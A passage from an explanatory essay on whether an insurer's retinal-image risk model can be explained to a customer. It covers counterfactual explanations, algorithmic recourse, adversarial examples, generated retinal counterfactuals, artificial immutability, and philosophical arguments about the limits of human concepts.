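Instead of describing retinal factor S, the insurer could tell Ana what would have had to differ for her to pay the normal premium. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which Wachter and colleagues proposed as a way to explain a decision without explaining the model. In their example, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The applicant has to understand what income is, but not how the bank's model works.

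### Finding the nearest change

To produce such a statement, a computer searches for altered data that would get the result the person wanted while differing as little as possible from the real data:

minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ the altered data, f the model, y′ the desired result, and d a measure of distance. The first term grows as the model's result for x′ gets further from y′, and the second grows as x′ gets further from x. The computer raises λ until the result is close enough to y′. The method resembles training, except that it changes the data and keeps the weights fixed.

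Which change counts as nearest depends heavily on how we measure distance. Suppose a bank subtracts twice an applicant's debt from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant who earns £40,000 and owes £5,000 scores 30. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. If income typically varies by £10,000 and debt by £2,000, earning £10,000 more is a distance of 1 and paying off the whole debt is a distance of 2.5, so the nearest change is £10,000 more income. If the bank squared the distances before adding them, the nearest change would be about £8,600 more income and £700 less debt, which is harder to explain and no more correct.

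Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race. With a poorly chosen measure, the search suggested a grade average of −1.6 for one student. With a better one, it produced explanations such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". For both Black students among the five published examples, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white, which exposed a bias in the network. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect.

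### Changes a person can make

Telling a loan applicant "you would have been approved if you were white" is useful evidence of bias, but the applicant can't act on it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) separates the question of why the bank refused a loan from the question of how the applicant can get approved next time. The second question is about *recourse*, a person's ability to get a better outcome by changing things they control.

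Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, add this restriction to the search:

minimise cost(a; x), such that f(x + a) is the desired outcome and a is in A(x)

The action a is a set of changes to the person's data, and A(x) is the set of actions open to that person. These can include gaining a doctorate, but not losing one or getting younger. For linear models, the software either finds the easiest action that would change the decision or proves that none exists.

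Ustun and colleagues tested their method on data about 30,000 credit card customers. Adjusting a setting so that the model used fewer features barely affected its error rate but left some people with no recourse. Among those who still had some, the median person had to move at least one feature by 39 percentiles, up from 20. One cause was a feature recording whether someone had *ever* defaulted on a loan, which a defaulter can't change. Ustun and colleagues point out that the lender could instead record whether someone had *recently* defaulted.

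A counterfactual can give good advice but explain a score poorly. *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (2026) examines a standard heart risk score built from named risk factors. Age appeared in 98.2 percent of the explanations that justified a score, but in none of the counterfactuals, which mostly suggested changing blood pressure or cholesterol. A patient who received only the counterfactual would know what to do but might never learn that their age had raised their score.

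### Why the advice can fail

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that recourse has to be about actions in the world, where changing one thing changes others. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) gives the example of telling someone to increase both their salary and their savings, although savings depend on salary. The person may need to do less than the advice suggests. In other cases, they may need to do more. Someone who changes jobs to earn more may lose points for having just started, and the bank may refuse them again.

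Wachter and colleagues knowingly ignored these connections. They reply that people also use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes, and that a mistake in one entry usually doesn't alter the others. If a clerk typed the wrong salary, correcting it doesn't change the applicant's savings. This justifies ignoring the connections when someone is correcting records, but not when they are planning a career.

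Other recent work examines whether the decision will stay the same long enough for the advice to help. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) treats recourse as repeated decisions about one person, whose hidden circumstances may change between them. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) considers people competing for limited places. If a bank can make only 100 loans and tells many refused applicants how to reach the cut-off, the cut-off will rise and some of them will fail again, even if the scoring formula hasn't changed.

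*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) adds that an action can improve a person's score without improving what the score is supposed to predict. The changes that Ustun and colleagues' software listed for loan applicants in a German dataset sometimes included having a telephone. Buying one probably wouldn't make anyone more likely to repay. If enough applicants bought one, having a telephone would stop predicting repayment, and the bank would have to change its model.

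All these problems arise even when people understand every feature. Ana's case is harder because her data are the pixels of a photograph.

### In a photograph, the nearest change may be invisible

A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by one brightness level, on a scale of 256, changes Ana's score by a thousandth of a point. Her score needs to fall 14 points, from 74 to the cut-off of 60. Changing 14,000 of the numbers, fewer than a tenth, by one level each would be enough. A real network isn't a simple sum, but tiny changes can add up in a similar way. The altered photograph would look the same to Ana, and the insurer could truthfully tell her that she would have paid less if this had been her photograph.

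The same calculation produces *adversarial examples*, the slightly altered images that make classifiers fail. Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name" and warned that counterfactuals would need more research before they could reliably explain decisions about images. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) later identified conditions under which common methods for producing counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent.

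Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally the same, and that a counterfactual explains something only if the altered features mean something to people, as income does and the brightness of pixel 80,412 doesn't. They conclude that explaining deep networks will require finding out what the hidden layers represent. If they are right, the insurer will have to examine the inside of its model.

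Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that the two can't be the same thing, because an adversarial example must also be *misclassified*. If a few dots around a handwritten 0 make a program read it as a 5, the program is wrong, because people can still see a 0. A program that never made mistakes would have no adversarial examples, but we could still find a counterfactual, the nearest image that it would read differently.

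This distinction works for handwritten digits, but it doesn't settle Ana's case. To know whether the model misclassified her altered photograph, someone would have to know the true risk of a person with that retina. No such person exists, so there will never be an insurance claim to check the prediction against. The invisible change may have caused the model to make an error, or it may have removed a faint but real sign of disease. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label.

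A larger, visible change would be easier to discuss but might not be the nearest one. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) judges a counterfactual image by how close it is to the original. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also requires that the changes not be too subtle. If a network relies on differences too faint to see, no image can fully meet both standards.

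### Pictures of an altered retina

Researchers can produce visible changes with a model that generates realistic images. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues altered retinal photographs to add or remove signs of diabetic eye disease. They added random noise to each photograph, then had a diffusion model (an image generator that learns to remove noise) restore it in small steps. At each step, a classifier pushed the image towards "diseased" or "healthy", and a penalty kept it close to the original.

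With an ordinary classifier, the added signs of disease were often hardly noticeable. The researchers made the changes clearly visible by adding a second classifier, trained to withstand tiny alterations, and keeping its direction for changing the image within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's. Six ophthalmologists and four AI specialists then viewed sets of two real photographs and one altered one. They identified the altered one 36.3 percent of the time, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing.

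The journal version, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025), also tested whether the changes were medically meaningful. Experts could classify the altered images just as well as real ones. But the changes were mostly bleeding and other damage that eye doctors learn to recognise in training, so the study couldn't show whether such pictures teach people an unfamiliar feature.

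The second classifier could also cause a problem, because it was trained to ignore very small differences. If S consists of such differences, the picture might leave S out and exaggerate something else that affects the score a little, such as vessel width. Ana would then see a clear change that had little to do with her premium.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing unfamiliar features. Its software searches for separate visual attributes that affect a classifier, then makes animations that strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time. A panel that included doctors and social scientists tried to interpret the animations.

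| What the network predicted | What the panel saw change | How the panel interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Wider retinal veins | Known effect |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known effect |
| Male sex | More visible vessels in the layer behind the retina | Opposite to earlier research, perhaps specific to this dataset |
| Low haemoglobin, from photographs of the outer eye | More eyeliner | Probably a sign of the patient's sex and age |

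In some other cases, the experts could see the change but could not clearly describe or explain it. The same might happen to Ana with S. She would still gain some information, since people might be able to learn a visible but unnamed feature from examples. However, Lang and colleagues say their method is meant for studying models and datasets and may not reliably explain a single result.

The finding about sex also shows why a convincing picture needs checking. Delavari and colleagues also studied a network that predicted sex, but found different signs, mainly in the branching and length of the retina's own vessels. *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* describes a network that generates scans of how an eye would look if its owner had been born the opposite sex. In these scans, the difference between the sexes in the thickness of one layer of nerve fibres was the reverse of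 what an earlier study had found in volunteers from the same British health project.

An altered image may even stop showing the same person's eye. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (Posada, Karbole and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of editing cross-sectional retinal scans. Four clinically trained readers each judged 240 pairs of scans. One method adds noise to the original scan and then removes it. When the researchers chose its settings only for realism and successful editing, the readers more often thought that the edited scan came from a different eye than from the same one. With the other two methods, they did about as well as with pairs of real scans. A picture labelled "your retina, with a score of 60" could therefore mislead Ana by showing someone else's retina.

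The insurer could avoid strange changes by altering only features that have names. *A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (2026) describes software that changes only the twistiness, length or width of the vessels. A doctor could explain every picture it made, but if S is none of these things, the software can't show it. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) goes further and defines a counterfactual partly by its use of "human defined concepts", which would exclude S.

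### Features that people cannot change

Even if the pictures showed Ana what S looks like, she couldn't rearrange her retina. A treatment that made her vessels an ordinary width would remove only 4 of the 14 points she needs to lose.

Ana may have no recourse in Ustun and colleagues' sense, meaning that no action open to her would lower her score enough. But proving this by their method requires a list of what she can change, and nobody knows whether S belongs on it. S may be fixed from birth, or it may fall when people take blood pressure tablets. Research on predictions that people can't change, such as *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025), could show an insurer that a rule based on age gives customers no recourse. For S, the insurer would first have to run medical studies to find out whether people can change it.

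In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Sandra Wachter (2022) argues that AI can sort people into groups that are unchangeable in practice, even if the underlying traits can change. Wachter names five sources of this *artificial immutability*. The table suggests how each could affect Ana.

| Source | How it could affect Ana |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The insurer never mentions that it uses S |
| Vagueness | It tells her only that she has a "high-risk retinal profile" |
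| Instability | It retrains the model every year, and the meaning of S shifts |
| Involuntariness and invisibility | She can't feel S or control it |
| Lack of a social concept | People with a lot of S have no name for themselves, so they can't easily find each other or campaign together |

Life insurers have long priced people by age, which Ana can't change either. But she knows her age, can plan for next year's premium, and can send a birth certificate if the insurer gets it wrong. She can't do any of this with S, and that is a stronger objection to S than her inability to change it. This supports Wachter's idea, but it also suggests that "immutability" is a slightly misleading name for the problem.

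Wachter concludes that European anti-discrimination law should protect groups like these, but finds no direct way to protect them under existing law. For now, Ana would probably have a stronger case if she could show that S was a proxy for a characteristic the law already protects, such as ethnicity.

### Assumptions behind a list of changes

Insurers and lenders could mislead people with counterfactuals even when every statement is true. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examine explanations that highlight a few features and withhold the rest. They find that these depend on several assumptions:

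- *Each change corresponds to a real action.* "Have less S" corresponds to nothing Ana knows how to do.
- *The training data show how to compare changes in different features.* The distance in the loan example treats £10,000 of income as equivalent to £2,000 of debt, but the two may not be equally hard for a particular applicant.
- *The features matter only to this decision.* Someone who works nights to raise their income may damage their health or family life.
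- *The model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes.* Under the old credit rule that awarded points for length of residence, an applicant who followed the advice to stay put would have lost points at first.

The decision-maker also gains power by choosing which changes to mention. If ten different changes would each have got someone a loan, the bank can mention the one that suits it and leave out one that would reveal discrimination. To choose the most helpful change, the bank would need to know a great deal about the applicant's life, which Barocas and colleagues see as a paradox because these explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy. Telling people about more of the possible changes would help, but it would also reveal more of the model, which companies often want to keep hidden.

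### What Ana can still ask for

Ana could ask for counterfactuals about her photograph instead of about S. She can understand "If we had used the photograph of your other eye, you would have scored 52", and the insurer can check it by running the model again. Such a counterfactual might reveal a smudge or a mislabelled file. Wachter and colleagues had this kind of error-checking in mind, and it doesn't require anyone to understand S.

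The insurer should also say how much the score varies between photographs of the same eye. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points. A customer whose long-run average is 60 would score 74 or more on a single photograph about 8 percent of the time. The average of four photographs would be that high only about once in 400 times. If Ana's average stayed at 74, she could be reasonably sure that the score wasn't an accident of one photograph, but she still wouldn't know whether it was fair.

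A different kind of test might help her more. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) considers cases in which obtaining missing information about a person can be part of reaching a better outcome. Ana can't lower S, but she could have a heart scan. For the scan to count as recourse, the insurer would have to state in advance which results would cancel the surcharge. Otherwise it could dismiss a clear scan by saying that S must predict some other illness.

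Finally, Ana can contest the use of S itself. The insurer could replace the photograph with blood pressure, smoking and other facts that customers can check and sometimes change, just as a lender could replace "ever defaulted" with "recently defaulted". In Google's study, five such facts predicted heart attacks and similar events about as well as the photograph did. Unless the insurer can show that adding S makes its predictions much better, Ana has a good argument for dropping it, even if she doesn't know what S is.

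## Whether a lay explanation is possible in principle

Ana can argue for dropping S without knowing what it is. The insurer might reply that it has already told her everything it could, because nobody could explain S to a layperson. Its lawyers could set out the argument like this:

1. A faithful explanation has to convey the concepts that the judgment depends on.
2. People cannot acquire some of those concepts, or a layperson cannot acquire them in the time available.
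3. So some judgments have no faithful explanation that a layperson could follow.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the second contains two different claims. If no human could ever form the concept of S, the insurer couldn't explain it to doctors or regulators either. If people could learn S with enough training, the insurer might owe someone an explanation, even if Ana has no time for the training.

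### Concepts that no human mind could form

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be things people could never conceive of. Edward's *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009) describes Nagel's example of people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They can't understand many truths that other adults can. Similarly, a more intelligent being might understand truths that no human could. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books makes a similar comparison with a dog's inability to understand calculus.

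These comparisons make it plausible that human minds have limits, but they don't show where those limits are. Edward adds that Nagel only explains why the idea of such limits is intuitive and doesn't answer other philosophers' reasons for rejecting it.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Armadillos, for example, are closed to elementary arithmetic. McGinn thinks people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. Introspection doesn't reveal how consciousness depends on the brain, and the senses present only things in space. People can infer things they can't observe, as they did with molecules, by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. But McGinn argues that inferences from physical observations lead only to more physical properties,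 none of which would explain consciousness.

Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, the argument doesn't apply to S. The network computes S from brightness values at positions in a photograph, which are the kind of physical, spatial properties McGinn thinks people can form concepts of. The argument still wouldn't apply if S were invisible, because McGinn accepts that people can conceive of things they can't perceive. For example, nobody can see radio waves, but engineers understand them well enough to build radios.

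The philosopher Jerry Fodor also thought that the mind's structure limits what people can understand. Discussing McGinn's position in *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind* (London Review of Books), he suggested that people may be "smart in the wrong way" to explain consciousness. In *Modularity of Mind* (1983), he had suspected that scientists had a serious hope of understanding only the mind's *modules*, specialised systems that work largely on their own. Scientists had made almost no progress on thinking in general, perhaps because it doesn't divide into modules.

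This is closer to the problem with S, because a large network may also have few parts that work on their own. But engineers can change a network's weights and test the effect, so slow progress in psychology is only weak evidence that humans cannot understand S.

### Whether a completely alien concept makes sense

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1973) doubts that anyone could make sense of a way of thinking completely different from our own. He links concepts to language, so beings with entirely different concepts would have a language that was "largely true but not translatable" into ours. But he argues that we understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true by translating it. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. He concludes that our grasp of truth does not let us call a language largely true if we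 cannot translate any of it.

Davidson adds that to interpret other people, we have to assume they are right about most things. We can then notice particular disagreements, though we can't always tell whether someone has a different belief or a different concept. If a companion sees a ketch, a kind of sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, they may have misjudged the boat or they may use the word differently.

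Some philosophers reject this reasoning. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples and argues that the step from "no untranslatable languages" to "no alternative conceptual schemes" relies on an equivocation.

But a concept like S is possible even if Davidson is right. He accepts that one language can have a simple term that matches nothing in another, and says people can understand such gaps when they can translate most of what surrounds them. The engineers know much about what surrounds S, including which photographs have a lot of it and how many points it adds. Davidson's argument is also about speakers who hold sentences to be true, and the insurer's network has no sentences.

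In his paper, Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and that a Saturnian offers to translate Plutonian for us. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was really translating. Using a language model to describe the insurer's network raises the same problem, because someone still has to check the descriptions against the network.

Nagel treated Davidson as an opponent who denied that reality could extend beyond what humans can think about. Edward disagrees, and gives the example of a child who knows the rules of chess and watches a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and show how on the board. The child can't follow, despite having every concept in the explanation, such as "king" and "move". Similarly, an explanation could consist entirely of ordinary English words and still be too complicated for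 any human to understand, and Davidson's argument doesn't rule this out.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), an episode of the Waking Up podcast, he bases this on the universality of computation. Any ordinary computer with enough memory and time can run any program that another computer can. Deutsch argues that the human brain is a universal computer too, so human minds differ from more powerful ones only in speed, memory and knowledge.

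People can make up for all three. They have used writing to extend their memories for thousands of years, and Deutsch expects they could add computer implants. If an alien's explanation required a terabyte of memory and a human brain held only 100 gigabytes, people could in principle enlarge their brains. Deutsch uses the same argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch* against the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that people can't.

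Commenters in a forum discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, object that limited memory also limits which ideas a person can have. They point out that people, unlike computers, can't be wiped and loaded with a new program. One commenter accepts that a person whose brain was gradually enlarged could come to understand anything, but says they might not be able to explain it to their earlier self, just as an adult couldn't explain the uses of advanced algebra to the child they once were.

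I think this reply is right about what explanations are for. Deutsch gives a good reason to doubt that machines have concepts that people could never understand. But Ana has to decide what to do about this year's premium, and it doesn't help her that someone with a larger brain could understand S.

### Following every step without grasping the whole

Ana could follow the insurer's calculation without any new concepts, just as a patient customer could work through the bank's formula. If the network multiplies and adds a million times for each photograph, the work would take her about 16 months full-time at ten seconds a step, and she would still not know why her score was high.

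People who say they understand a calculation may mean only that they can carry it out. A forum commenter makes this point with the Ackermann function, whose values quickly become too large to write out. With unlimited paper and time, the commenter could compute one of the larger values by following the rules, but this would have little to do with understanding the result. Someone who understands a result can relate it to other things they know and predict how it would change with different inputs. Similarly, chess players can check every move in an endgame table and still see no plan.

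*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) uses a similar distinction against McGinn. People are *representationally* closed to something if they could never produce a true theory of it. They are *psychologically* closed to a theory if they could never grasp it intuitively, even with the theory in front of them. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence, which is mostly about how baffling consciousness seems, supports only psychological closure, so scientists might one day write down the correct theory and still find it baffling.

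The insurer's engineers are already in roughly this position. Their list of weights describes exactly how the network computes S, although nobody can grasp the list as a whole. So people aren't representationally closed to the calculation. They may still lack a true theory of what S corresponds to in the eye, which is a separate question that can't be settled from the weights.

Vlerick and Boudry also stress that cognitive closure applies only to problems humans can't solve in principle, not to those they leave unsolved for lack of time, interest or money. By this standard, the insurer can't call S inexplicable just because its engineers are busy with other work.

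### Patterns with no short description

A judgment can also be impossible to explain even if it involves only familiar concepts. Suppose an insurer knows 20 yes-or-no facts about each customer, such as whether they smoke. These facts can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. A *rule* assigns "high risk" or "low risk" to each combination, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules.

Now suppose the insurer wants to describe its rule in a letter of 50 words, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000⁵⁰ such letters, including all the ones that make no sense. Even if every letter described a different rule, the share of rules with a letter of their own would be

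10,000⁵⁰ / 2^(1,048,576)

The number of possible 50-word descriptions has 201 digits, while the number of possible rules has more than 315,000. So almost no rule has a 50-word description, no matter how clever the writer or reader is.

Rough descriptions don't help much either. A rule chosen by coin flips would agree with any given rule on about half of the combinations. For nearly every possible rule, even the best 50-word letter would give the right answer for fewer than 52 percent of the combinations. The *compression argument* holds that nobody can summarise a pattern that has no short description.

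The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that real models use such patterns. Most of the rules in this count are random lists of answers. A model could learn one only by seeing nearly every combination, because the cases it had seen wouldn't help it predict the rest. A model that predicts well for new customers must have found some regularity.

A description of that regularity may still be far too long for a letter. A fairly small network might have a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, which is as much information as 1.2 million words picked at random from a vocabulary of 10,000. Many of the weights may be redundant, so a much shorter description could exist. But mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest description of every pattern. The insurer could search for years without finding a short description of S, and that would not show that none exists.

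New words make descriptions shorter, but somebody has to learn them. The insurer can already call the feature "S". If the definition of S takes up 300 pages, using the name shortens the insurer's letter, but the reader still has to learn the definition to understand it.

A long rule can still produce decisions that are easy to explain. In a large decision tree, for example, each person's decision depends on only one path through the tree. The compression argument therefore limits what the insurer can tell Ana only if her score depended on a large number of parts of the network at once, as Ben's depended on the bank's 2,000 features.

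### Hours of training and minutes of reading

Ana may spend five minutes on the insurer's letter. The people who learned to tell men's retinas from women's had about three times as long, including practice with feedback, and were still often wrong. The chess players who studied AlphaZero's concepts had spent their lives on chess. So even if people can learn S, a layperson probably can't learn it from a letter.

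This limit differs in kind from the one McGinn had in mind. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch mentions Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents him from learning it. Ana might be able to learn S in the same sense, but she has a job and other commitments.

Laypeople also differ widely in how well they read. Deutsch's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, cites a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy. He says people at that level couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch attributes this mostly to culture and education rather than to any fixed limit of their brains. Even if he is right, an insurer has to write to these customers as they are now, and a letter that a graduate could follow might be useless to many others.

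Society can change some of these limits. Suppose people need 40 hours of training to recognise S, and 2,000 customers pay more because of it. Training all of them would take 80,000 hours. If the insurer instead paid to train one independent adviser, who spent half an hour with each customer, the training and consultations would take 1,040 hours. Ana still wouldn't have the concept, but she could ask the adviser whether her photograph showed a lot of S.

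If a lack of time were enough to make explanation impossible, the insurer's argument would also rule out ordinary explanations by human experts. A cardiologist can't teach Ana to read a heart tracing in five minutes, but can tell her that part of her heart isn't getting enough blood. That is a good explanation even though Ana knows much less than the cardiologist about what it involves. So an explanation doesn't always have to convey the expert's concepts in full.

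### Using a word that nobody has mastered

The philosopher Hilary Putnam called this kind of reliance on experts the *division of linguistic labour*. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still meant elms, because other people could tell the difference. Burge made a similar point with his example of a patient who only partly understands the concept of arthritis.

In both cases, some human has mastered the word. If no human has mastered "S", Ana might have to defer to the network, as Cappelen and Dever suggest people could. The network can do part of an expert's job, because it can sort new photographs by how much S they have, and it does this more consistently than most experts sort things in their own fields.

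But people also rely on experts to tell them what follows when a word applies. A botanist could warn Putnam that a fungal disease kills elms, and a doctor can tell a patient with arthritis which treatments might help. The insurer's network outputs only a risk score, so Ana can't learn from the network whether S gets worse with age or whether a treatment would lower it.

Experts can also correct one another. If one botanist mistakes a beech for an elm, another can point to the leaves or test the tree's DNA. What would count as a mistake about S depends on how people define it. If "S" means whatever the network measures, the network's measurement of S in a photograph can never be wrong, although its predictions based on S can be.

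"S" could instead stand for whatever property of the eye the network is detecting. It would then be more like "gold", a word people used for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers. On Putnam's theory, the word referred to gold all along because the samples were all one substance. People may therefore be able to name something before any expert has mastered it. But this works less well if the samples have no single thing in common, as with jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. If S is a mixture of camera quality, ancestry and vessel shape, there may be no one property of the eye for "S" to name.

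So the argument's first premise is too strong. The letter "You have a lot of S" is faithful and sufficient even though Ana lacks the concept of S. But deference only lets her refer to S, and she would need an expert who knew more about it to use the letter.

### True descriptions that leave things out

The insurer might be able to tell Ana something useful about S without a full account of it. Suppose the engineers find that smoothing out the fine texture in the upper part of her retina lowers her score by 12 points, and careful checks show that the smoothing itself isn't to blame. They could then write:

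> Fine texture in the upper part of your retina added about 12 points to your score, and your slightly wide vessels added 4. Without these, you would have scored 58 and paid the normal premium. We do not know which aspect of the texture matters.

This letter leaves out more than half of what S contributed, but it still explains the outcome, because Ana needed to lose only 14 points to reach the cut-off. It also gives her something she can act on. For example, she can ask an eye doctor whether a cataract could have affected that part of the photograph.

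It helps less if Ana wants to know how the insurer would treat someone else. If she saw another customer's photograph, she couldn't tell whether its texture would raise the score. She doesn't know what to look for in the texture, just as the ophthalmologists didn't know what to look for in the optic disc when attention maps highlighted it.

A much vaguer description from the insurer wouldn't help Ana, though. "Something in your photograph raised your score" is true, but she couldn't use it to check for a mistake or make an argument.

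The insurer could also give Ana evidence that the score is reliable, such as test results from other countries and other cameras. She can understand that evidence without knowing anything about S.

People often rely on evidence of this kind. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, Deutsch says that passengers who board a plane trust that engineers have maintained it to roughly the standard the passengers would apply themselves. Patients trust that a doctor's advice comes from a process that catches errors, and if they learn that the process is poor, they can look for another doctor. Ana has much less reason to trust the score if only the insurer has checked it.

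But such evidence doesn't explain a particular result. A patient who trusts a hospital's laboratory can still ask what an abnormal blood test means.

### What the argument rules out

Whether the insurer's argument succeeds depends on what Ana is entitled to expect from an explanation.

| What the explanation has to do | Does the argument show that it is impossible? |
|---|---|
| Let a person grasp the network's whole computation at once | Probably, for any large network |
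| Teach Ana to recognise S and reason with it | Probably, if she has only a letter; not if she has time to train and S turns out to be learnable |
| Account for the outcome in terms she can use | Only if the outcome depends on too many small features, or on one that nobody can describe usefully |
| Report one true factor and how much it contributed | No, if engineers can find a factor she understands |
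| Give evidence that the score is reliable | No |

The claim that no human could ever form the concept doesn't rule out a lay explanation under any of these standards, because nobody has shown that a real model depends on such a concept. The compression argument does rule out a short and complete account of a model whose rule has no short description, and Ben's case shows that it can also rule out a short account of a single decision. There isn't enough time to teach Ana a difficult concept by letter, but she could still be given a coarser explanation or an adviser.

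The stricter reading of the Court of Justice's ruling is close to the third standard in the table, and the argument might succeed against it in some cases. If it did, the insurer would still have to explain its decision and would have a reason to use a different model.

In Ana's case, the insurer can't show that no explanation of S is possible, so it would be claiming more than it knows if it said so in a letter. It could truthfully write that its engineers had searched for six months and hadn't found one.
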